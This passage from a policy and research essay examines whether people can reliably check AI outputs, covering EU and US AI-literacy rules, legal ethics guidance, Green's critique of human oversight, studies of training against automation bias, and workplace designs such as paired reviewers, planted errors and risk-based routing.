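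Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in its guidance on the new wording, *AI literacy*, that organisations need neither a standardised course nor a certificate, but should record what training they gave, how long it took and who attended. These records don't show whether staff gained any skill, although the regulator also recommends evaluating whether the training met its objectives. It warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of an organisation's duty of care, especially if it leads to harm. Employers may therefore still have a legal reason to care whether their staff learned anything.

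The Omnibus postponed Articles 14 and 26 without rewording them. The delay is 16 months for recruitment, credit scoring and similar uses. The main reasons were that technical standards were late and some national authorities were not yet in place. A type of system lawfully on the market before the new deadline can stay on sale without additional obligations as long as its design doesn't change.

The Omnibus also narrowed the oversight rules. For some regulated products, the European Commission can limit Article 14 where existing product law gives equivalent protection. AI in machinery moves to separate machinery rules. The Commission must carry over the Act's design requirements to those rules, including the requirements on oversight, but it is not required to carry over Article 26. A factory could therefore have a machine designed for human oversight but no duty under the AI Act to put a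 competent person in charge of it, though workplace safety law may still require one.

### American guidance on evaluating outputs

The U.S. Department of Labor (2026) issued an AI Literacy Framework on 13 February 2026 as voluntary guidance for people who design training. The framework has five content areas: understanding AI principles, exploring uses of AI, directing AI effectively, evaluating its outputs and using it responsibly.

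The U.S. Department of Labor's framework describes checking in more detail than the AI Act, which defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding needed for informed use of AI and awareness of its risks. The department expects workers to compare an output with trusted sources, judge whether it is complete and clear, look for missing steps or faulty assumptions, ask whether it serves its purpose, and apply their own expertise. The planner who opened the original report to check the 12% was comparing an output with a trusted source. The department also recognises that general AI literacy may not be enough, and that employers may need to define how much skill each role requires.

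The Labor Department's AI literacy framework does not explain how an employer could find out whether someone is able to check AI outputs. The department suggests exercises such as comparing AI-generated work with human work. It also recommends that training programmes evaluate whether participants gain practical skills, but lets them choose the method. Fisher Phillips' *Labor Department Shows Employers How to Boost AI Literacy for Workers* (2026) points out that the framework contains no worker protections or new regulatory requirements. Yet the department tells workers that they remain responsible for what they produce with AI, and an employer could quote that statement to a worker who had been given neither training nor time to check.

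### A professional rule for lawyers

Professional rules can expose the individual checker to discipline. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued on 29 July 2024, applies lawyers' existing ethics rules to generative AI. Lawyers must reasonably understand what their AI tools can and cannot do, or draw on the expertise of someone who does. They must also verify the output, to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. The association's opinions are advisory, but state authorities enforce similar ethics rules and can suspend or disbar a lawyer who breaks them.

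A lawyer who can't judge the output therefore has a legitimate alternative to signing it unchecked. Under the opinion, law firm managers should also set AI policies and see that staff are trained, so they share responsibility with whoever signs.

In one of its examples, a lawyer uses AI to summarise many long contracts. She need not read them all if she has already compared the AI's summaries of a smaller set with the contracts and found the summaries accurate. This is a sensible way to test the tool, but it assumes that the lawyer can judge the summaries correctly. If she can't recognise a bad one, she will conclude that the tool is reliable and stop checking.

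### Green's objection

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that oversight rules assume abilities people have not shown. He reviewed 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised human discretion, and 7 called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

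Green's evidence comes mostly from risk scores and facial recognition, not from chatbots. Police in London judged facial recognition matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often departed from algorithms' advice, typically for the worse, for instance by detaining people the algorithm recommended releasing. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

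Some official guidance treats constant agreement with an algorithm as a sign that nobody is really overseeing it. This guidance can lead people to override more decisions without judging them any better, as can a warning to trust the AI less. Suppose a benefits agency's algorithm wrongly grants or refuses 20 of every 100 claims. A caseworker reverses 30% of the wrong decisions and 10% of the right ones, so she corrects 6 errors and introduces 8, which leaves 22 wrong decisions. If her manager asks for more overrides but her ability to tell right decisions from wrong ones (d′) stays the same, she might reverse 47% of the wrong decisions and 20% of the right ones. She would then correct about 9 errors and introduce 16, leaving about 27 wrong decisions, even though she would look like a more active overseer in the agency's records.

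Green's other main argument is that oversight rules make flawed systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that there is no reason to use a score if it may never change a sentence, and that if it may change one, the court should have examined its quality more closely.

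Oversight rules can also shift blame onto the people who use an AI system. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the people who chose such a system more responsible than the officers who used it.

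The claim that people can't oversee algorithms reliably is too broad for some tasks. A lawyer can look up a citation in a minute, but a judge can't look up whether a defendant will commit another crime. Green also mentions an evaluation in which staff overrode many of the errors made by a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and leaves open how far better design could improve oversight. The evidence is strong enough to reject the assumption that oversight works by default, but it doesn't show that oversight always fails.

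Competence duties answer part of the objection. Green examined the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, not the final law. Under Article 26 of the final law, an agency that appoints an unqualified overseer itself breaks the law, which makes it harder to put all the blame on that person. Read literally, the article could even stop an agency from using a high-risk system that nobody is competent to oversee. But it doesn't help when a system would be unjust even if it made no mistakes, which is how critics see police facial recognition. Training may also fall short, since Green cites research in which it reduced automation bias without eliminating it.

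### Does anyone have to prove that they can catch errors?

None of these rules requires evidence that a particular checker can tell right outputs from wrong ones. Once Article 26 applies, an authority could ask a deployer how it knows its overseers are competent, but might accept a job title and a training certificate as an answer. Lawyers must pass an exam, but it tests their knowledge of the law rather than their ability to spot a plausible case that doesn't exist.

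Green found that none of the policies required agencies to test how people and an algorithm work together before adopting it, and proposed making such tests compulsory. Agencies would run experiments first with laypeople and then with practitioners, publish the results, and obtain public approval. They would also keep monitoring how staff use the algorithm. Such testing and monitoring would provide much better evidence than a training record, but an average result could still hide large differences between checkers.

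Testing individuals takes more work. If a regulator wants to be 95% confident that a checker catches more than 80% of errors, a perfect score on 14 planted errors would be enough, because someone who catches exactly 80% would find all 14 with a probability of 0.8¹⁴, or about 4%. A checker who misses one error would need to catch the other 21 in a test of 22. The test would also have to include plenty of correct outputs, so that nobody could pass by rejecting everything. If the AI makes one error in every 100 outputs, it would take about 1,400 outputs to produce 14 real errors, so the employer would have to plant errors for the test.

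Such a test seems a modest burden for a system that helps decide who receives welfare payments, but it would be excessive for most uses of a chatbot. That is a good argument against putting the test in Article 4, but a weaker one against putting it in Article 26. A pass would apply only to the system and task tested, so the employer would have to repeat the test whenever either changed substantially.

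## What training changes

An employer partly meets Article 4 by sending its staff on an AI course, even if none of them gets better at catching errors. But the argument for human review depends on its fourth premise, that training can close gaps in people's skill. Testing this premise requires a trained group, a similar untrained group, and AI outputs with known errors for both groups to check, and few studies have all three.

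### How a warning can turn into distrust

In a small experiment, *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) gave 36 Estonian students in their last year of school one of two texts about ChatGPT. The full text explained how a language model predicts the next piece of text, where it goes wrong (with screenshots of real mistakes) and how to use it well, and took 4.3 minutes on average to read. The other students read only a general introduction, which took 0.9 minutes. All the students then saw GPT-4o's answers to eight maths puzzles meant for younger pupils, four of which were answered wrongly, and decided whether to use each answer.

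| | Full text (19 students) | Introduction only (17 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 49% | 56% |
| Right answers rejected | 37% | 19% |
| Good decisions, out of 8 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| d′ (telling right from wrong) | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| c (slowness to reject) | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The last three rows follow from the first two. The difference in accepted errors could easily be due to chance, but the increase in rejected right answers was statistically significant. The lower d′ may also be due to chance, given so few students, but nothing suggests the full text made them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

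Reading about an AI's failings can change how common a person thinks errors are without teaching her to recognise one. In the formula for when to reject an output, the strength of evidence needed is proportional to the ratio of right outputs to wrong ones. If a student thinks ChatGPT gets one puzzle in five wrong, that ratio is 4. If reading about its mistakes convinces her that it gets half of them wrong, the ratio drops to 1, and she will reject an answer on evidence a quarter as strong as she needed before.

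Puppart and Aru doubt that general distrust explains their results, because it should also have led students to accept fewer wrong answers. But their sample is too small to rule it out. Based on the published averages, the 95% confidence interval for the change in accepted errors runs from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13. The full text may therefore have made students about 18 points more likely to reject any answer, right or wrong.

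Many of the students also seem to have lacked the maths to solve the puzzles, and reading about ChatGPT could not teach it to them. In the 69 cases where they rejected a wrong answer, they picked the correct one from the four remaining options 22 times, or 32%, when guessing would have given 25%.

Distrust does more harm when errors are rare. If 5 of every 100 answers were wrong and students behaved as they did in the experiment, those who had read the full text would reject 0.4 more wrong answers and 17 more right answers than the others.

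Short texts sometimes work. Puppart and Aru cite an earlier experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Lowering people's trust is much easier than correcting both errors. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 274 people either played the part of a language model going through its training or did a control activity. Average trust in AI fell from 5.13 to 4.70 in the role-play group and from 4.91 to 4.54 in the control group, probably because both activities covered AI's limitations. The role-players rated their own AI literacy higher afterwards, but self-ratings are poor evidence of skill. An employer that judged the two activities by how wary people became would have rated them about equally.

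### Practising with a chatbot

The two-hour French school workshop in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* gave pupils both information and practice. They first discussed common problems in AI answers. Then, in small groups, they received a goal and a draft prompt, predicted whether the prompt would work, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt if necessary. The exercises did not use the science problems on which the researchers later tested the pupils.

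Two days later, the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

| | Workshop (76 pupils) | No workshop (40 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 52% | 67% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74% | 79% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59% | 28% |
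| Average score for final answers, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Workshop pupils were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. They were better on average at telling complete prompts from incomplete ones (a d′ of 0.53 compared with 0.28), but that difference could be due to chance. The clearest change was in what pupils did after a poor prompt. That change alone would be useful, because people who know that an AI can be wrong often fail to act on that knowledge.

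The study is weaker than a randomised trial. The researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable, but their statistical tests treated pupils as if assigned individually. If one class had a better science teacher, the resulting difference in scores could look like an effect of the workshop. Of the 162 pupils who began the study, the researchers excluded 19 who did not finish all six problems. Another 27, more than a fifth of the workshop group, attended the workshop but missed the test. The other group had no workshop before the test, so it could not lose pupils this way. End-of-year scheduling caused the absences, so they may have had nothing to do with ability, but the remaining workshop pupils could still have been the more diligent ones.

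The test also came too soon to show whether the habits last. An incomplete prompt usually produces a vague answer, which is easier to notice than a confident false one. The workshop did not cover checking facts against outside sources, so a pupil who learned everything in it might still copy the hospital's 12%.

### Trials without an untrained group

The most intensive training in this research is a 20-hour AI course for physicians in Pakistan. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* tested 60 physicians who had taken the course, half of them randomly given access to GPT-4o. The 58 who finished worked through up to six written cases. Those with GPT-4o scored 71.4% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 27.5 percentage points.

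Both groups in the trial had taken the course, so the 27.5-point difference measures the effect of giving trained doctors access to the model. The trial didn't test the conclusion drawn by LUMS, the Lahore university whose researchers led it, that training in how to evaluate AI outputs is essential, though it may be right. Akhtar (2025) had registered this design in advance in *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*, with at least ten hours of training for every participant.

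The American trial of 50 physicians described earlier is a poor substitute for the missing group. Access to GPT-4 raised the median score there by only two points, but those doctors scored far higher without AI, used an older model and worked through different cases. Training is therefore only one of several possible reasons for the difference.

Even the trained doctors in Lahore scored 11.5 points lower with GPT-4o than GPT-4o did alone. But LUMS reports that physicians beat the model in 31% of cases, which involved warning signs and details of the patient's situation that the model seemed to have missed. Doctors notice such things because of their medical training, and the trial can't show whether the AI course helped them raise what they noticed.

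A second Lahore trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether trained doctors catch errors in AI advice. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training, which included critical evaluation of AI output. Half could consult GPT-4o's unaltered advice on six cases. For the other half, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three of the six. According to Veeva's *automation bias in physician llm diagnostic reasoning*, the errors were subtle, but trained doctors should have been able to identify them.

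The doctors who received flawed advice scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. Because half of their cases had sound advice, the loss on the cases with flawed advice was probably about 28 points. Using the advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group used it.

Bad advice still misled doctors who had taken the course. The trial can't show how much the course helped, because no untrained doctors received the same flawed advice. The course prevented nearly a third of the loss if untrained doctors would have lost 40 points on those cases, but none of it if they would have lost 28. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a third Lahore trial, which tested warning signals, also recruited only trained physicians.

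Before-and-after studies can confuse the effect of training with the effect of using AI. *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence* (2026) gave 326 physicians from 39 countries a test without AI, then a 1.5-hour online course, then a similar test with GPT-4. Their average score rose from 56.9% to 77.6%, but doctors who simply copied GPT-4's answers might have improved as much. Only a fifth of the eligible physicians completed the study, and they were probably more motivated than the rest. The course told participants to examine AI outputs instead of accepting them as they were, but total scores can't show whether they did.

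### Better users are not always better checkers

Many workplace courses teach people to get more out of AI, which can make their work worse when the AI is wrong. Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran a field experiment at Boston Consulting Group in which consultants worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it. One task was a business case on which GPT-4 tended to mislead people. MIT Sloan reports that performance on it was 13 percentage points lower with GPT-4 alone than without AI, and 24 points lower with GPT-4 and the overview.

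Dell'Acqua explains the drop by saying that people "switch off their brains" and follow the AI. The overview may have made this worse by making them more confident in the tool, or by helping them get more persuasive answers from it. A current model might solve the same case, so the size of the loss is out of date. But unlike the Lahore trials, the experiment included a group with the same AI and no training, and compared with that group, the training did harm.

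*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment comparing two kinds of training among 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap. Some learned the features of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Others learned to treat it as a "thought partner", or a smart intern who needs context and feedback, and practised refining its answers over several prompts. Each employee then wrote a response to colleagues' concerns about AI. The second group wrote better documents, but only at the top of the quality range.

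Several things could have distorted this result. One group came in the morning and the other in the afternoon, after a different group exercise. The main comparison includes only 210 documents, and the AI model that graded them was sensitive to their length. Farach and colleagues, who work for Microsoft, acknowledge these limitations. They also did not measure whether anyone caught an error, and a well-organised document can contain a false figure.

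The University of Melbourne's *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* reports that employees with more AI literacy and training engage more critically with AI and make fewer errors. This survey evidence doesn't show that training caused the difference, because careful employers may both train their staff and check their work.

### Learning where an AI fails

A course can teach people which questions an AI is likely to get wrong, instead of making them more suspicious in general. *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically* describes a randomised trial of this approach with 592 Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had no university education. Each participant saw an animation, a set of images or control material, then rated how likely they were to ask ChatGPT various health questions.

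For riskier questions, which would normally need a clinician's judgement, average intention to use ChatGPT was 2.42 out of 5 after the animation, 2.69 after the images and 3.12 in the control group. The materials made no difference for lower-risk questions. Participants responded more selectively than the Estonian students, although their trust in ChatGPT's answers fell overall. People don't always do what they intend, and the trial did not test whether anyone could recognise a bad answer, though people who take dangerous questions to a pharmacist instead don't need to recognise one.

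Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for patterns in a model's errors that would be worth teaching. They assess each pattern, such as a type of maths problem, with two measures:

coverage = errors that fit the pattern ÷ all of the model's errors

error ratio = errors that fit the pattern ÷ right answers that fit the pattern.

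A useful pattern covers many of a model's errors and few of its right answers. "Complicated questions" might cover most of the errors, but it would also include so many right answers that avoiding all such questions would be wasteful. Stringham and colleagues used a minimum error ratio of 0.5, or one wrong answer for every two right ones. On a set of school maths problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo had five types of problem above this threshold, which together covered 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had only one, which covered 11.2%. Someone who learned GPT-4o's pattern perfectly would still have no warning of nearly nine in ten of its errors. As models improve, lessons about typical failures go out of date and may also become less useful.

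Researchers taught 20 people, mostly doctoral students in the field and their friends, where GPT-3.5 Turbo was strong and weak. Before and after the lesson, participants decided whether they would use the AI for each of the same 20 questions. Eighteen became better at anticipating the AI's failures. The study had no untrained comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from seeing the questions twice.

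The results also varied widely by subject. Accuracy at anticipating failures rose from 13% to 87% for questions about global facts but fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% for machine learning. Stringham and colleagues think participants applied descriptions to questions that the descriptions didn't fit. A rule about where an AI fails helps only people who can recognise when it applies, which again takes some knowledge of the subject.

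Mozannar and colleagues found in an earlier study that teaching people such patterns did not make them more accurate when they answered questions with a language model's help. Stringham and colleagues suggest one reason is that a person may know the AI is unreliable on a question but be unable to answer it herself. At work she could pass the question to someone else, so a test that counts only her own right answers may underestimate what she learned.

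### What feedback teaches

Checkers have little to learn from if they never find out which of their decisions were wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much feedback matters, without offering a training course. Participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI that was assigned to argue consistently for the right answer with some people and for the wrong answer with others.

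| | AI with a record of being right | AI with a record of being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People learned the right answer after each conversation | Persuaded 67% of the time | Persuaded 21% of the time |
| People received no feedback | Persuaded 38% of the time | Persuaded 48% of the time |

People who got feedback learned within a few conversations to distrust an AI that misled them every time, but people without feedback did not. Those who learned seem to have learned mainly which AI to trust, and less how to judge an answer. Even with feedback, an assistant that had been right in the first four conversations could persuade people of a false answer in the fifth. In general, the AI was not reliably more persuasive when it argued for the truth, except with people who were already very confident of their answer.

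Rare errors limit what people can learn from feedback at work. If an AI is right 99% of the time and its errors occur at random, a user has a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of seeing no errors in 50 answers. Feedback on those answers would only teach her to accept them. To practise recognising errors, she needs examples that someone has chosen or planted. She should also know how rare errors are in normal use, so that she doesn't expect them as often as they appeared in training.

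### Higher averages and narrower gaps

Few of these studies can separate the effect of training from everything else that changed.

| Study | Training | What the researchers measured | Untrained comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | Text, about 4 minutes | Wrong answers accepted, right answers rejected | Yes, with a short introduction |
| *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* | Workshop with practice, 2 hours | Use of prompts, follow-up questions, judgement of answers, final scores | Yes, by class |
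| *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically* | Animation or images | Intentions, knowledge, trust | Yes |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in MIT Sloan | Overview of prompting | Performance on a case where GPT-4 misled people | Yes |
| *Train Yourself as an LLM* | Role-play of a model's training | Self-rated AI literacy, trust | Yes, but its activity also covered AI's limits |
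| Farach and colleagues | "Thought partner" session | Document quality | No, standard training instead |
| First Lahore trial | Course, 20 hours | Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI | No |
| Second Lahore trial | Course, 20 hours | Diagnostic reasoning with sound and flawed advice | No |
| *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence* | Online course, 1.5 hours | Test scores without AI before, with AI after | No |
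| Stringham and colleagues | Descriptions of a model's strengths and weaknesses | Anticipating the model's failures | No |
| Hayden and colleagues | Lecture and one case with a chatbot | Diagnostic accuracy before and after AI | No |

Practice looks more promising than information alone, mainly because of the French workshop. The evidence for feedback comes from Jones and colleagues' experiments, which did not test whether people became better at judging individual answers. Using examples from people's own subject makes sense because a lack of subject knowledge often held participants back, but none of these trials compared subject-specific training with a general course. A course for the hospital planners that combined all three would give them AI summaries of their own reports, some with planted errors, and show them after each one what they had missed.

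Even if such a course raised the average, it might not help the people who most need it. Suppose strong checkers go from catching 80% of errors to 90%, and weak checkers from 20% to 30%. Both gain ten points, but weak checkers go from missing four times as many errors as strong ones (80% versus 20%) to missing seven times as many (70% versus 10%).

None of the studies tested whether training narrows the gap between strong and weak checkers in catching errors, and the indirect signs conflict. In Stringham and colleagues' study, people without graduate-level training in computer science improved by 20 percentage points and the others by 11, but these are subgroups of only 20 people. In *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence*, the standard deviation of the physicians' scores fell from 15.7 to 12.7 points. That could be because everyone had the same AI on the second test, since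 Riedl and Weidmann found that working with an AI reduces differences between people.

Hayden and colleagues found that the weakest medical students improved most after consulting a chatbot, but such a result can arise by chance. If everyone in a group catches half of a test's eight planted errors in the long run, those who find two on the first test and those who find six will both average four on the next. The gap between low and high scorers would seem to close even though nobody had learned anything. An untrained group would show how much of the change comes from luck.

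Other results suggest that training widens the gap. In Farach and colleagues' experiment, the benefit appeared only among the best documents. In the French study, final scores varied more among pupils who had attended the workshop than among those who hadn't (standard deviations of 3.9 and 3.0 points), though the classes may have differed from the start.

The Estonian students who read the full text varied less in how many wrong answers they accepted, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points, compared with 34 for those who read only the introduction. Each student saw four wrong answers, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 25 points if every student had the same 49% chance of accepting each one. The students who read the full text were about as alike as they could be, but they still accepted about half of the wrong answers and rejected more than a third of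 the right ones.

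## Designing roles and tools around unequal skill

If training leaves many people unable to catch errors, human review depends on whether organisations can arrange work so that capable people check what matters. An employer can change who reads an output, when they see it and what the tool shows them. Most of these changes take time, and several work well only if people and machines make different mistakes.

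### Pairing strong and weak checkers

The hospital planning office could have two people read every AI summary. Suppose that half the staff catch 80% of errors and the other half catch 20%, as in the earlier example, and that an error gets through only if both readers miss it. If the office pairs people of similar skill, a strong pair misses 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of errors and a weak pair misses 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, for an average of 34%. If it pairs each strong checker with a weak one, every pair misses 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%. Mixing the pairs cuts missed errors by more than half without improving anyone's skill.

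Pairing people of unequal skill, instead of pairing like with like, reduces the average miss rate by half the squared difference between the two individual miss rates, here (0.8 − 0.2)²/2 = 0.18. The gain therefore shrinks quickly as the individual rates get closer. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, inexperienced radiologists gave a wrong grade after 80% of the wrong suggestions and very experienced ones after 55%. With those rates, pairs of like skill would miss 47% of wrong suggestions on average, and mixed pairs 44%.

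These figures assume that two people miss errors independently, but colleagues often miss the same ones. The next table keeps the individual catch rates at 80% and 20% but lets the misses overlap.

| Overlap between misses | Pairs of like skill miss | Mixed pairs miss |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 34% | 16% |
| Nobody can catch 10% of the errors | 38% | 18% |
| Nobody can catch 20% of the errors | 42.5% | 20% |
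| Complete: all weak checkers catch the same easy fifth, and all strong checkers the same four fifths | 50% | 20% |

In the last two rows, a mixed pair catches no more errors than its stronger member would alone. The strong half of the staff would read every summary in either case, so the weak partner only adds reading time. Even when the partners' mistakes are independent, the weak partner reduces the share of errors that get through only from 20% to 16%. Most of the benefit of mixed pairs comes from putting a strong checker on every output, which requires the office to know who its strong checkers are.

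Adding a second reader also produces more false alarms. If each reader independently rejects 10% of correct outputs, at least one of the two will object to 19% of them. If the AI errs once in 100 outputs, two readers will wrongly flag about 188 of every 1,000 outputs, compared with 99 for one reader, and someone has to settle each case.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

A checker can also act as a kind of second reader by writing down her own answer before she sees the AI's. She then has something to compare the AI's answer with, as the planner had when 12% struck her as too low.

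Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people answer logic and estimation questions before seeing advice from GPT-4o. They chose this order partly because showing advice alongside the question can lead to artificially high over-reliance. But everyone in the experiment answered first, so it doesn't show how much answering first helps.

People may also benefit less from good advice once they have formed their own answer. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which diagnostic suggestions clearly improved physicians' accuracy if they came before the physicians had formed a hypothesis, but had little effect afterwards.

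One way around this is to treat a disagreement as a reason to look again, not as a reason to overrule the AI. Suppose that a checker answers yes-or-no questions correctly 75% of the time, the AI is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 27.5% of the questions:

AI wrong, checker right: 0.05 × 0.75 = 3.75%

AI right, checker wrong: 0.95 × 0.25 = 23.75%.

If she kept her own answer whenever she disagreed with the AI, she would be wrong six times out of seven. But those disagreements include three quarters of the AI's errors, so it makes sense to recheck just those questions. A weaker checker who is right 60% of the time would disagree with the AI on 41% of the questions and flag only 60% of its errors. Answering first therefore gives people who know less about the subject more questions to recheck, while flagging fewer of the AI's errors. It also uses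 up much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

### Why people miss rare errors

People become worse at finding things they seldom see. In a 2005 experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to search cluttered images for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found the same pattern among radiologists. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of a hospital's screening service, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six radiologists later read the same cases in a session where half the cases showed cancer, and they missed 12% of the cancers.

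This effect probably occurs because people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they decide that something is wrong. Wanting stronger evidence is often sensible, as the earlier formula for when to reject an output implies. The table applies that formula to a checker with a d′ of 2.1 who considers missed errors and needless rejections equally bad.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Errors she catches | Right outputs she rejects | Errors that get through per 1,000 outputs |
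|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | 15% | 73 |
| 10% | 50% | 2% | 50 |
| 1% | 13% | Under 0.1% | 9 |

Her ability to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones is the same in every row. The better AI makes the work much safer overall, but with an error rate of 1% she catches only about one of the ten errors in 1,000 outputs. If a missed error were 20 times as bad as a needless rejection, she would catch 61% of errors and reject 3.5% of correct outputs. An employer can therefore raise the catch rate by making clear which errors are serious and by not penalising people for false alarms.

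The table assumes that she searches equally hard in every row, but in Huang and colleagues' model, even the best checker stops trying once the AI is accurate enough. Reading a summary differs from searching an image, so the size of the effect in office work is uncertain.

### Testing checkers with planted errors

Because weapons are rare in real baggage, airport screening software adds images of them to X-rays of real bags and then shows screeners whether they missed one. An employer could similarly plant errors in AI drafts. This would reveal which errors each person catches, give people feedback that ordinary work rarely provides, and make errors less rare. Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that short bursts of searching with frequent targets and feedback helped people find rare targets later.

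An employer has to plant many errors to change how common errors are. If the AI errs once in 100 outputs, the employer would have to add about 100 faulty drafts to every 1,000 real ones to bring the share of wrong drafts up to 10%. About one draft in 11 would then be a fake, and the checker in the table would still miss half of the fakes. The employer needs a reliable way to remove the ones she misses before a planted dose reaches a patient. Planting errors only occasionally takes less effort and still measures skill, but does less to keep people alert.

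The fake mistakes also have to resemble the AI's real ones. If they are always changed numbers, staff will learn to check numbers and may overlook a missing paragraph.

### Sending risky outputs to qualified reviewers

An organisation can send the riskiest outputs to people who can judge them, instead of having everyone check everything. This saves reading and makes errors more common among the outputs a reviewer sees. Suppose 10 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and a rule selects 80 that include eight of the errors. One in ten of the selected outputs is then wrong. A reviewer who behaves like the checker in the table would catch about four errors by reading only those 80, compared with about one by reading all 1,000. The selected outputs may be harder to judge than average, which would reduce this gain.

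It is hard to find a rule that picks out the AI's errors. An obvious candidate is to use the AI's own confidence. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5-mini and over 420 online participants, on questions covering general knowledge, fact-checking, long documents and the detection of deception. The AI answered 68.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 49.9% for the majority answer of several people. Sending questions to people when the AI was unsure raised accuracy to 69.3%, a gain that could easily be due to chance.

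The people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect rule for choosing between their answers could have added at most about nine points to the AI's accuracy. The AI's confidence did not identify those questions well, and in the deception tasks it was no better than chance at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. The participants were not experts, and qualified reviewers might have been right on far more of the questions the AI got wrong.

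A rule can also assign reviewers by subject and stakes, which doesn't require the AI to detect its own errors. The hospital could require a pharmacist to read anything containing a dose, and someone who has worked with outpatient clinics to read any clinic figure used in a budget. Such rules fit Article 26 of the EU's AI Act, which requires that competent people oversee high-risk systems. However, they miss errors in outputs that looked harmless, and they send reviewers many high-stakes outputs that contain no mistakes.

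People and AI systems may also be good at spotting different things. In one of the deception datasets, people noticed attempts to manipulate someone, while the AI was better at detecting technical threats. An organisation that knew of such a pattern in its own work could assign each kind of check to whichever is better at it.

### A traffic light from three other models

Other AI models can supply the warning instead. The third Lahore trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (June 2026), tested this with 72 physicians who each had at least ten hours of training in using language models. They worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

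The warning told physicians in the treatment group how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, or standard test. For each case, it also showed a numerical accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light, which the researchers derived from the average rating of three language models from different families. The control group saw the recommendations without the warning. Reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in, and the treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

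This is one of the better results for a design meant to reduce over-reliance, though the interval includes gains too small to matter much. If the whole benefit came from the three flawed cases, it averaged about 15 points on each. In the second Lahore trial, flawed advice on half the cases lowered physicians' scores by 14 points overall. A gain of 7.6 points would offset about half of that loss, but the two trials used different models, and their errors may have differed in difficulty.

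The result doesn't show that the physicians became better at recognising errors, because they could have scored higher simply by ignoring advice that came with a red light. Three other models had already assessed each recommendation, so part of the checking had moved from people to machines. The trial also can't show how much the benchmark figure contributed, because the two parts of the warning appeared together.

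Testing with planted errors probably makes such a light look more reliable than it would be in real use. The researchers had altered ChatGPT's advice, so the other models had no particular reason to make the same mistake. An error that ChatGPT makes on its own may come from an unusual case or a widespread misconception that also misleads the other models, and the light would then wrongly show green. Two human readers who tend to miss the same errors pose the same problem. Anyone can follow a traffic light, so it could help weak checkers the most, but they are also the least able to notice when it is wrong.

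### What the tool shows the checker

Even without a second model, the way a tool presents an answer can affect how well people judge it. Spitzer and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with scans and a short description. One group had no AI, and the others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three formats.

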